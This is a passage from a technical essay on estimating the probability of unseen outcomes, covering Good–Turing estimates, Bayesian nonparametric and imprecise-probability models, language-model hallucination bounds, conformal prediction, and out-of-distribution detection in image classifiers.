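$d$ has to exceed 18 at $c=0.1$, but only 2 at $c=0.5$. So reserving a probability is useful even when the value is unknown, because she can work out how much would have to be at stake for the catch-all to change her choice. If $d$ is zero, the catch-all has no effect and she can safely normalize.

But $c$ has to be the probability after the tests, and a prior of 10 per cent could by then have become anything from 0 to 99.86 per cent, depending on $x$. The sign of $d$ is also uncertain, because contaminated strips would be a reason to retest, while an unusually dangerous strain of salmonella, also missing from the list, would be a reason to close at once.

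Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot now imagine. They use a person's choices to derive both a probability of such discoveries and a utility for consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist. For example, someone who pays extra to avoid an untested option may be giving the unknown a low utility. The theory shows that such attitudes can be consistent, but it is little help in deciding which utility is reasonable.

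The inspector may know more about her actions than about the unlisted possibilities. She can still close the restaurant after a retest, but a retest can't undo the damage of a mistaken closure. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises a similar concern about binding commitments, using the example of a player who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. It warns that advanced AI systems could make catastrophic commitments because their priors lack important hypotheses. That is a reason to postpone irrevocable choices when waiting does little harm, which may not be the case with salmonella. Records of earlier inspections would help her more than a reserve alone, because she could count how often the explanation was one nobody had listed and check whether closing at once had been a mistake in those cases.

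## Statistical estimates of the probability of something new

The food inspector's single set of tests can't tell her how probable an unlisted explanation is, but a file of old cases can. Suppose she has 20 records of earlier positive tests, each with the cause that investigators eventually found:

| Cause | Records |
|---|---|
| Undercooked chicken | 7 |
| Dirty chopping boards | 5 |
| Broken fridge | 3 |
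| Sick cook | 2 |
| Contaminated test strips | 1 |
| Unwashed salad | 1 |
| Leaking drain | 1 |

The unseen mass is the total probability of all causes that are not yet in the file. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of observations whose kind appeared exactly once:

$$G=\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{3}{20}=15\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared once and $n$ is the number of observations.

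The inspector can see why this works by removing one record at a time and checking whether its cause appears among the other 19. The cause is new in three of the 20 checks, so a file of about this size has lacked the next cause 15 per cent of the time. The estimate requires only that the next case come from the same source as the old ones. The inspector doesn't need a list of possible causes or the probability of the evidence under the catch-all hypothesis.

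That leaves 85 per cent of the probability for the known causes, although their raw shares of the file add up to 100 per cent. In the extreme case where all $n$ words in a large sample are different, each word has a raw share of $1/n$, but their true total probability is almost certainly near zero.

I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, recalled that Turing devised the method while trying to break the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse certain entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to be one he had already seen. Good published the analysis in 1953.

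### How far off the estimate can be

On average the estimate is too high by at most $1/n$, so most of its error comes from the luck of the draw. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, put a limit on that luck. Whatever the distribution, the unseen mass $U$ satisfies

$$U\le G+(2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 9 percentage points for 10,000 observations and 0.9 points for a million. For the inspector's 20 records it is over 100 points, so the bound tells her nothing.

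Her typical error is smaller than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of Good–Turing is about $0.61/n$ under the worst-case distribution, which for 20 records means an error of roughly 17 percentage points. No other method can guarantee much better, because every estimator has an average squared error of at least about $0.25/n$ under some distribution, or 11 points here. Her estimate of 15 per cent is therefore rough, but it is based on some data, unlike the 10 per cent she reserved earlier.

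These are absolute errors, and an estimate accurate to within one percentage point is no help when the unseen mass is a tenth of a point. Suppose a machine fails in one particular way in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and otherwise works. In a sample of 1,000 runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that the failure never appears, in which case the estimate is 0 and the true unseen mass is 0.1 per cent. There is also a 37 per cent chance that it appears exactly once, in which case the estimate is 0.1 per cent and the true unseen mass is 0. The two errors cancel only on average. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. Good–Turing does best when there are very many rare kinds, as there are with words.

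### When the observations are not independent

McAllester and Schapire's bound assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. If a clerk files every record twice, no cause appears exactly once, so the estimate falls from 15 per cent to 0 even though the restaurants have not changed.

*Just Wing It* (2024) analyses the same failure in sequences that tend to repeat their last value. Suppose each record repeats the previous cause with probability 0.9, perhaps because inspectors keep returning to the same kitchen, and otherwise draws a fresh cause from an enormous number of equally likely ones. A cause then appears exactly once only if its own record and the next one are both fresh, so the estimate settles at about 1 per cent. But the next record has a 10 per cent chance of showing a new cause, and a case from an unrelated kitchen would almost certainly show one. The estimate is far too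 low in both cases, and more records of the same type don't improve it. *Just Wing It* remedies this by holding out a whole window of neighbouring observations instead of a single one.

A change in the source makes the estimate even less reliable. If the restaurants switch to a new supplier tomorrow, the old file gives no reason to expect that 15 per cent of the new cases will have new causes.

### Fixing the reserve in advance

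Good–Turing takes the unseen mass from the data, whereas Bayesian models usually build it into the prior. The best-known example is the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant with an endless supply of tables. When $n$ customers are seated, the next one joins a table of $n_k$ people with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and starts a new table with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

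Each customer stands for an observation and each table for a kind. The probabilities add up to one because "a new kind" is an outcome of its own.

With $\alpha=1$, the probability of a new cause after 20 records is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. For a fixed $\alpha$, this probability depends only on the number of records. It is the same after 20 different causes as after 20 repetitions of one cause, whereas the Good–Turing estimate is 100 per cent in the first case and 0 in the second. Statisticians therefore usually fit $\alpha$ to the data. The inspector found seven causes in 20 records, which is the average number the process produces when $\alpha$ is about 3.4. The probability of a new cause is then 14.5 per cent, close to the Good–Turing figure.

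The process also assumes that new kinds become scarce quickly. With $\alpha=1$, the expected number of kinds in 1,000 observations is only about 7.5. An extension, the Pitman–Yor process, makes the probability of a new kind increase with the number of kinds already seen. It fits word counts better because rare words keep turning up even in the largest collections of text.

### Leaving the reserve unallocated

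Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) uses the same fraction for a different purpose. Bernard (2006) introduces the model in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* with Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants the probability that a future marble is red. A common Bayesian method adds one imaginary marble of each possible colour before counting. Nobody knows how many colours are possible, and the method gives 2/9 if there are three but 2/16 if there are ten.

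Walley adds a fixed number $s$ of imaginary marbles and leaves their colours open. If a fraction $t_i$ of them has colour $i$, the probability of that colour is

$$\frac{n_i+s\,t_i}{n+s}.$$

Since $t_i$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the result is an interval, which Hutter, in *Robust Estimators under the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, writes as

$$\left[\frac{n_i}{n+s},\ \frac{n_i+s}{n+s}\right].$$

With $s=2$, the probability of red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, no matter how many colours the reasoner lists. The interval has width $s/(n+s)$, the same expression as the probability of a new table in the restaurant.

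For 8 successes in 10 trials, with $\alpha$ and $s$ both equal to 2, the reserve is 2/12, or 0.17. The models place it differently:

| | Success | Failure | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant process | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Walley's model, two outcomes possible | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0 |
| Walley's model, "something else" listed | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.17 |

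The Chinese restaurant process assigns the whole reserve to an explicit outcome, while Walley's model leaves open how to divide it among the outcomes in the frame. If the frame includes "something else", the restaurant's numbers are one member of Walley's credal set, the one in which both imaginary observations are of a new kind. The middle row is right for a program that can only print 0 or 1, but it would be a mistake for the inspector, because new causes keep appearing in the inspector's file.

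The data do not determine $s$. Walley suggested 1 or 2, as *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) notes. With $s=2$, ten trials without a failure lower the upper probability of failure from 1 to 0.17, and a hundred lower it to 0.02. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with several safety components failing together, considers this decrease too fast for events that have not yet been observed, and recommends an interval of values for $s$.

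Limiting $s$ overcomes the inertia of a totally ignorant credal set, but only if observations cannot be misrecorded. Suppose there is a small chance that any marble's colour is recorded wrongly. The credal set includes priors that are almost certain the bag is entirely red, and under those priors each recorded blue marble is probably a recording error. The upper probability of red therefore stays at 1 however many blue marbles are drawn.

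### Unknown objects and unrecorded facts

Besides new kinds, models of an open world may have to handle uncertainty about how many objects exist and whether two observations concern the same object. Bayesian Logic (BLOG), a modelling language that Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2005, can represent both kinds of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) explains that BLOG drops the usual assumptions that all objects are known in advance and that different names refer to different things.

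A BLOG model describes how to build a possible world step by step. In the terms of *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (2012), number statements add objects to the world and dependency statements set their properties. For a small example, suppose an urn contains either one ball or four, with equal probability, and each ball is independently blue or green, also with equal probability. Someone draws a blue ball, puts it back, and draws a blue ball again. The query is whether it was the same ball. Three histories fit the observations:

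| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| One ball in the urn, blue | 1/2 × 1/2 = 8/32 |
| Four balls, the same blue ball twice | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 2/32 |
| Four balls, two different blue balls | 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32 |

The probability that it was the same ball is therefore 10/13, or 77 per cent, up from 62.5 per cent before anyone saw a colour. The probability that the urn has only one ball rises from 50 to 62 per cent.

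The same reasoning helps to work out whether two differently spelled citations refer to the same paper. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) models the unknown papers and authors as draws from Dirichlet processes. The Chinese restaurant process describes these draws, so the chance that the next citation refers to a paper not yet cited is again $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. These models have no missing probability, because they spread all of it over possible worlds. But they allow new objects only of types that the modeller has declared. A model that includes only papers and authors, for example, gives no probability to a citation referring to a film.

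Open-world probabilistic databases use intervals instead. An ordinary probabilistic database stores facts with their probabilities and treats every unrecorded fact as false. This is a poor assumption for databases that software compiles from the web. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) points out that such software keeps only the facts to which it assigns the highest probabilities. İsmail İlkan Ceylan and colleagues proposed the open-world version in 2016. It allows each unrecorded fact any probability from 0 to a fixed limit $\lambda$. Each choice of these probabilities gives one distribution, and together the distributions form a credal set.

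Suppose a database contains "Ada visited the restaurant" with probability 0.8, "Ada took a sample" with 0.5 and "Ben visited the restaurant" with 0.6, all independent. It has no record of whether Ben took a sample, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The query is whether some inspector both visited and took a sample. If Ben's sample has probability 0, the answer is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. If it has probability 0.3, the answer is

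$$1-(1-0.4)(1-0.6\times0.3)\approx0.51.$$

So the query has a probability between 0.4 and 0.51. For queries built only from "and", "or" and "there is", setting the probability of every unrecorded fact to 0 always gives the lower bound, and setting them all to $\lambda$ gives the upper bound. The bounds can be much harder to compute for queries with "not".

The upper limit becomes useless when there are many unrecorded facts. If the city has another 1,000 inspectors and the database has no facts about them, each could have visited and taken a sample with probability 0.09, so the upper probability is practically 1. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* therefore adds constraints on the unrecorded facts. A fixed $\lambda$ fails altogether when there are infinitely many possible facts. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) instead completes a database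 with independent new facts whose probabilities have a finite total, such as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, because infinitely many of them would be true if the total were infinite.

### Facts seen once and the errors of language models

Some facts appear only once in the large collection of text used for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) connected the share of such facts to the rate at which a model makes up false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to questions that a model can answer with "I don't know".

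Their setting consists of facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. For each question, chance picks one correct answer from a list, independently of all other questions. The training data are independent examples without errors, in which the response is either the correct answer or "I don't know". Let $r$ be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With probability at least 99 per cent, the model's error rate satisfies

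$$\text{err}\ \ge\ r-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln n}{\sqrt n}-\delta,$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Here $\delta$ compares the training text with the model's own output. It is the difference between the shares of each that the model gives a probability above $1/E$.

By Good–Turing, $r$ is close to the probability that a new question has an answer that never appeared in training. The training data contain no information about those answers, so the proof can treat them as random draws made after training. A calibrated model still produces dates about as often as dates appear in its training text, and a date chosen without information is wrong 364 times out of 365.

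Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this figure. With a million training examples, the third term is almost 12 percentage points, so before subtracting $\delta$ the guaranteed error rate is about 8 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for 100 million examples. Also, $r$ is a share of examples rather than distinct facts, so in the inspector's file it would be 3 out of 20 records, not 3 out of 7 causes.

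The bound can't be raised much. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above $r$. The model memorizes every answer in the data, guesses evenly on the rest, and says "I don't know" as often as the training text does. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 version of the bound was weaker in one respect, because one form of it guarantees nothing once the training data are large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless the facts meet a further regularity condition.

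Independence is again the most doubtful assumption. Websites copy each other, so a birthday from a single obituary may appear on five pages and no longer count as seen once. $r$ then understates how much remains unseen. A low $r$ doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kalai and colleagues point out that references to books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

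A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and still satisfies the bound, because its $\delta$ is large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore says that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A base model has to imitate its training text, including the confidence with which people state birthdays, so it spreads the unseen mass over specific dates. Later training can move that probability to "I don't know", which makes the model less calibrated in this sense, but scoring rules that give no credit for abstaining discourage this shift.

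### Prediction sets with an "everything else" option

Someone who can only query a language model can still estimate how much of its range of answers remains unseen. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use this estimate to build prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A list of the model's answers can't include the correct one if the model never produced it, so Noorani and colleagues add a label, "everything else", that stands for every answer not yet sampled.

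Suppose ten queries about a sum return 42 four times, 44 and 24 twice each, and 40 and 12 once each. Two answers appeared once, so the unseen mass is about 0.2. Noorani and colleagues also derive an estimate of how much one more query would lower it, $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that appeared twice and $t$ is the number of queries. Here the estimate is 0.04. Their method keeps querying while this estimate is above a threshold that depends on the total budget, so it uses more queries on questions where they lower the unseen mass more.

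The method then scales the shares of the sampled answers to add up to 0.8 and gives each answer a score:

| Answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 44 and 24 | 0.16 each | 0.84 each |
| 40 and 12 | 0.08 each | 0.92 each |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The score for a sampled answer is one minus its probability. The score for "everything else" is two minus its probability, so it enters a set last. The prediction set includes every answer with a score up to some cut-off. A cut-off of 0.85 gives a set of 42, 44 and 24. The method finds the cut-off by scoring the correct answers to a separate batch of questions and picking a value that covers 95 per cent of them.

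On 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, answered by the model Mixtral-8x7B, the sets reached their target of 95 per cent coverage and included "everything else" 16 per cent of the time. Two earlier methods with the same average number of queries included it 70 and 61 per cent of the time, but Noorani and colleagues had to add that label to both methods, which were not designed for it. The advantage was smaller on questions about dates, at 25 per cent against 32 and 51. The share that includes "everything else" matters as much as the coverage, because a useless method that always returned "everything else" would never miss the right answer.

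The counts depend on which answers are treated as the same. Noorani and colleagues had a language model group answers with the same meaning. If it had separated answers that differed only in wording, almost every answer would appear once and the unseen mass would seem close to 1. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies a related problem, the probability that a new observation is similar to some value seen exactly $k$ times, where $k$ is at least 1. Any similarity rule is allowed if it is fixed before seeing the sample, and one observation may be similar to several others. Holding out one observation at a time still works for $k$ up to half the sample, with an average squared error of order $\sqrt k/n$, the same order as for exact matches. It can fail completely when $k$ equals the sample size. If all ten answers are 42, removing one leaves an answer seen nine times, so the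 estimated probability of repeating an answer seen ten times is 0, even if the model always outputs 42.

The main weakness of measuring unseen mass from a model's own output is that the model can keep repeating a wrong answer. If all ten answers are identical but the correct answer is 44, the estimate of 0 is accurate for the model's next answer but leaves no probability for the correct one. The separate batch of questions corrects for this on average. If the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times on more than 5 per cent of those questions, a target of 95 per cent would raise the cut-off to 2 and put "everything else" into every set. But the correction assumes that new questions resemble those in the batch, and the model could be unanimously wrong far more often on an unfamiliar kind of question.

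## Experiments with classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have studied unfamiliar inputs most thoroughly in image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A network that knows only cats and dogs computes a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so even a picture of an airplane comes out as some mixture of cat and dog. Suppose one picture gets a score of 10 for cat and 8 for dog, and another gets 1 and −1:

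| Scores | Cat | Dog | Total before dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 25,007 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.1 |

Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 2 for both pictures, so the probabilities are identical. The totals of the exponentiated scores differ by a factor of about 8,100. Normalizing discards no information if the total is meaningless, as it is for odds of 3 to 2, but only an experiment can show whether that is true of a classifier.

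### Keeping the total

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the total to recognize out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the network's training data. Their energy score is

$$E=-\ln\left(e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}\right),$$

so a low total means a high energy. The two pictures above have energies of −10.1 and −1.1, which makes the second one more suspect.

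One example uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's confidence was nearly 100 per cent for a photograph from that collection and 99 per cent for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The total was about 60 times as large for the familiar photograph as for the house number.

To compare detectors, researchers usually set each detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of familiar pictures, then measure its miss rate, the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. Over six collections of unfamiliar pictures, replacing the highest softmax probability with the energy lowered the average miss rate from 51 to 33 per cent. For a network with 100 classes, the rate fell only from 80 to 74 per cent.

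The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so if both pictures in the table show cats, they contribute the same loss. Training therefore doesn't set the total directly, although Liu and colleagues argue that it pushes down the energy of familiar pictures. The total is a by-product of how the network arrives at its scores, and a different way of training can change what the total indicates.

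### When the total misleads

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that scores based on a classifier's outputs measure doubt about which known label fits, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup is familiar, but several labels fit it. They tested whether such scores could separate familiar photographs with several labels from photographs of unknown classes. A random familiar photograph scored as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one only about 60% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.6), compared with 50% by chance.

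The opposite error also occurs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely because its training had not required it to tell them apart. A detector that measured distances between features did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. Across 14 larger classifiers, output-based scores, including energy, had an average miss rate of over 60 per cent.

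*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) explains misses like these with the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that detectors react to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a cat half hidden behind a curtain may get a low total, and a dog with enough cat-like features may get a high one. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information from features that the network's small weights suppress, and they report significant improvements over earlier methods.

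Even an exact model of how common each input is among familiar inputs would not be enough to detect unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve around 2, and both kinds are equally frequent. The inputs −2 and 2 are then equally rare among familiar inputs, but 2 has an 88 per cent chance of being unfamiliar and −2 has a 0.2 per cent chance. Detection depends on the ratio of the two curves, but a classifier's training data come only from the familiar one.

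### How detectors rank in 2026

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50. Different training methods were used to teach the versions the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before computing an energy, had the best average rank (5.15). GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, had an average rank of 6.54. The plain softmax score was among the lower-ranked detectors.

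No detector was best in every case. The kind of unfamiliar picture explained 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training method explained another 21 per cent. SCALE performed close to its best on the classifier with the original, basic training. Methods that blend training pictures, such as MixUp and CutMix, narrowed the range of the highest scores, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlapped more.

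A harder test came in September 2026 from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They looked for unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet itself, among 2,597 of its 50,000 validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to no class. Annotators identified 655 that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as an aquarium fish that the original labels call an electric ray. Averaging the published results for eight classifiers gives:

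| Detector | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 78% | 0.74 |
| SCALE | 77% | 0.71 |
| Energy | 73% | 0.73 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70% | 0.80 |

The last detector compares how far a picture's internal features are from those of the nearest known class with how far they are from the training pictures as a whole. Energy had a lower miss rate than softmax on seven of the eight classifiers, but a higher AUROC on only three. SCALE, which did best on ResNet-50, had an AUROC of 0.47 on one of the other networks, worse than guessing. Every combination of these classifiers and the 21 detectors tested had a miss rate of at least 64 per cent.

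### A class for everything else

A more direct remedy is to add a class called "none of these". In the simplest version, this class always has the same score, say 3. It then gets a probability of 0.0008 for the picture with scores 10 and 8, and 0.87 for the one with scores 1 and −1. Its probability is above one half exactly when the total for the known classes is below $e^3$, about 20. An energy threshold is therefore equivalent to an extra class with a fixed score.

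Designers need to train the extra class on examples of "none of these" so that its score depends on the picture. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) takes these examples from a second collection that is mostly separate from the known classes. *POEM* (2022) used a better method for choosing them, which reduced the average miss rate of such a class from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 100 classes, training on the energy instead of an extra class lowered the miss rate by another 2 points.

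Those low rates depend on the examples. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) points out that a "none of the above" class relies on examples that represent the unseen conditions well. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none of the above". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

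*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) found the same pattern on a larger scale. The extra class helped with the kinds of unfamiliar picture seen in training, but did little better than ordinary softmax on other kinds. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that the extra class was almost never the best option.

The entropic open-set loss, introduced in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), did better in the 2024 evaluation. It uses the same examples, but instead of adding a class, it trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when none of them fits. A drawback is that an even spread can also mean that the picture fits several known classes equally well. When Li and colleagues tested a similar method, outlier exposure, it lowered a network's accuracy on altered pictures of known classes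 by more than 10 per cent.

Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained much better results by adding many specific names for unfamiliar things. They used models that compare a picture with written labels, and measured what share of the total similarity went to the 1,000 known names. With only the known names, the average miss rate of the best detectors was 78 per cent. It fell to 59 per cent when they added 20 close relatives of each known class, proposed by the language model GPT-5.4. When they supplied the correct names of the 655 unfamiliar pictures, it fell to 14 per cent, and to 6 per cent for the best model.

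Those last two figures are only a best case, because the correct names would not be available in use. They do show that the models' features already contain most of the information needed, but the list of outcomes is incomplete. The most effective remedy is a longer list, as it was for the program that prints a 7.

### Open-set recognition without new examples

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, an early method that works on a trained network. For each class, OpenMax averages the score vectors of the correctly classified training pictures and fits a curve to the 20 largest distances from that average. If a new picture's score vector is far from the averages for its top-scoring classes, OpenMax lowers those classes' scores and adds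 the amount removed to the score of an "unknown" class. It then applies softmax to all the scores, including the one for the unknown class.

For example, if OpenMax halves scores of 10 and 8, the known classes keep 5 and 4, and "unknown" gets the remaining 9, which gives it a probability of 98 per cent. But if it halves scores of 1 and −1, "unknown" gets a score of 0 and a probability of only 31 per cent. The formula therefore reacts weakly to a picture whose scores are all low. Bendale and Boult recognize that such pictures can be accepted as known, and they also reject any picture whose highest probability is too low.

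The test set for OpenMax had 80,000 pictures: 50,000 from the known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more pictures correctly than softmax with a threshold. Ten years later, *RankOOD* (2025) reported an error rate of 33 per cent for OpenMax on clearly different pictures, against 35 for softmax. On unknown classes that resembled the known ones, OpenMax did worse than softmax, with an error rate of 63 per cent against 55.

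### Networks that leave mass unassigned

Evidential networks, which Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced in 2018, replace softmax with an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each of the $K$ classes. The masses are

$$m_k=\frac{e_k}{K+\sum_j e_j},\qquad m_{\text{unassigned}}=\frac{K}{K+\sum_j e_j}.$$

Evidence of 8 for cat and 2 for dog gives masses of 0.67 and 0.17, and leaves 0.17 on the whole frame. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model produced the same numbers for 8 successes in 10 trials, but there the 10 was a count of actual observations. A network trained on ordinary labelled pictures outputs the 10 itself, and the dispute is about whether that number behaves like a count.

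*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) argues that evidential deep learning does not correctly measure the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. That uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate and eventually vanish. The paper proves that, for a common family of training objectives, the networks' estimate of it stays at a constant level for familiar inputs even with infinite data. In the paper's experiment, networks trained on larger datasets were more accurate, but their uncertainty estimates hardly changed.

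Other proofs show the reverse problem. According to *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, some evidential losses are lowest when the network leaves no uncertainty. These findings are compatible because they concern different losses. The optimum has no uncertainty unless the loss includes a term that rewards it, and then the designer's settings largely determine the level. The amount of data doesn't determine it in either case. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the uncertainty is relative, not absolute, so it might rank one picture as less certain than another, but its size means little.

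Defenders reply that evidential learning is a useful heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* concedes the theoretical point about its own method, and relies on a term that rewards uncertainty and on early stopping. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it means 0.17 can no longer be read as a mass that someone could use to price a bet or weigh against the harm of a mistake. That reading was the main reason to prefer evidential networks to an energy score.

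*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) addresses a more practical fault. It shows that a network learns nothing from a training picture for which it currently outputs zero evidence, and that accuracy suffers on large, complex datasets. It adds a term to the training objective so that the network can learn from these pictures too. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) develops this repair further but doesn't address the objection about the size of the uncertainty.

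Random-set networks assign scores to sets of classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) proposed the design, and *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) developed it into a classifier whose output is a belief function, which also defines a credal set. The classifier learns from ordinary labels, and a picture of a cat counts as an example of every set that contains "cat". It can put a mass of 0.6 on {cat, dog} when it can't distinguish between the two, and Smets's formula turns the masses into betting probabilities. Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, and a thousand classes form far too many to score, so a designer must select which sets to include.

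Both kinds of network treat the missing probability as ignorance about which class in the frame is correct. If the frame is {cat, dog}, a network shown an airplane can at best assign a large mass to the whole set, although an airplane is neither. The 2026 rankings do not settle how well such a mass warns of unfamiliar inputs, because Krumpl and colleagues and Rozumnyi and colleagues tested only detectors that can be added to an already trained model.

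Li and colleagues also argue that if uncertainty did shrink with data as intended, it would become less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks would have no uncertainty left about how to separate them. They observed this decline in a small Bayesian model with a single adjustable layer. A more flexible model might stay uncertain far from its training data, so the experiment doesn't show that every such method must fail.

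### What no detector can learn

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems for learners that see only familiar data. The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all future inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 1 and nothing else makes no mistakes. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the same detector is wrong half the time, while one that also rejects everything from 0.9 to 1 is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

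The training data are the same in both situations, so the learner cannot determine from them which detector to use, however much data it has. Always rejecting the range from 0.9 to 1 does not solve this, because the unfamiliar inputs could just as well fill any other tenth of the interval, and a detector that rejected every tenth would accept nothing.

Learning becomes possible with assumptions about what may appear, and Fang gives conditions under which it succeeds. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reverses several of the negative results by weakening the definition of learnability. The usual definition requires one number of training examples that suffices for every possible situation, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the situation. For instance, if unfamiliar inputs always keep some distance from familiar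 ones, enough examples will reveal the boundary, but a smaller distance requires more examples. Someone who doesn't know the distance can't know whether the training set is large enough.

### What a benchmark can show

A benchmark replaces the missing assumption with a collection of unfamiliar pictures, and its results hold for similar pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran one classifier on 15 collections, using the best of the 21 detectors for each. The miss rate was 1.2 per cent for wild plants and 65 per cent for their own 655 photographs.

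Which added words work better can also depend on the collection being tested. When Rozumnyi and colleagues added 5,000 general dictionary words that were far from the known classes, the models missed only 1 per cent of the plants, compared with 40 per cent with GPT-5.4's list of close relatives. On the 655 photographs, the models missed 75 per cent with the dictionary words and 59 per cent with GPT-5.4's list.

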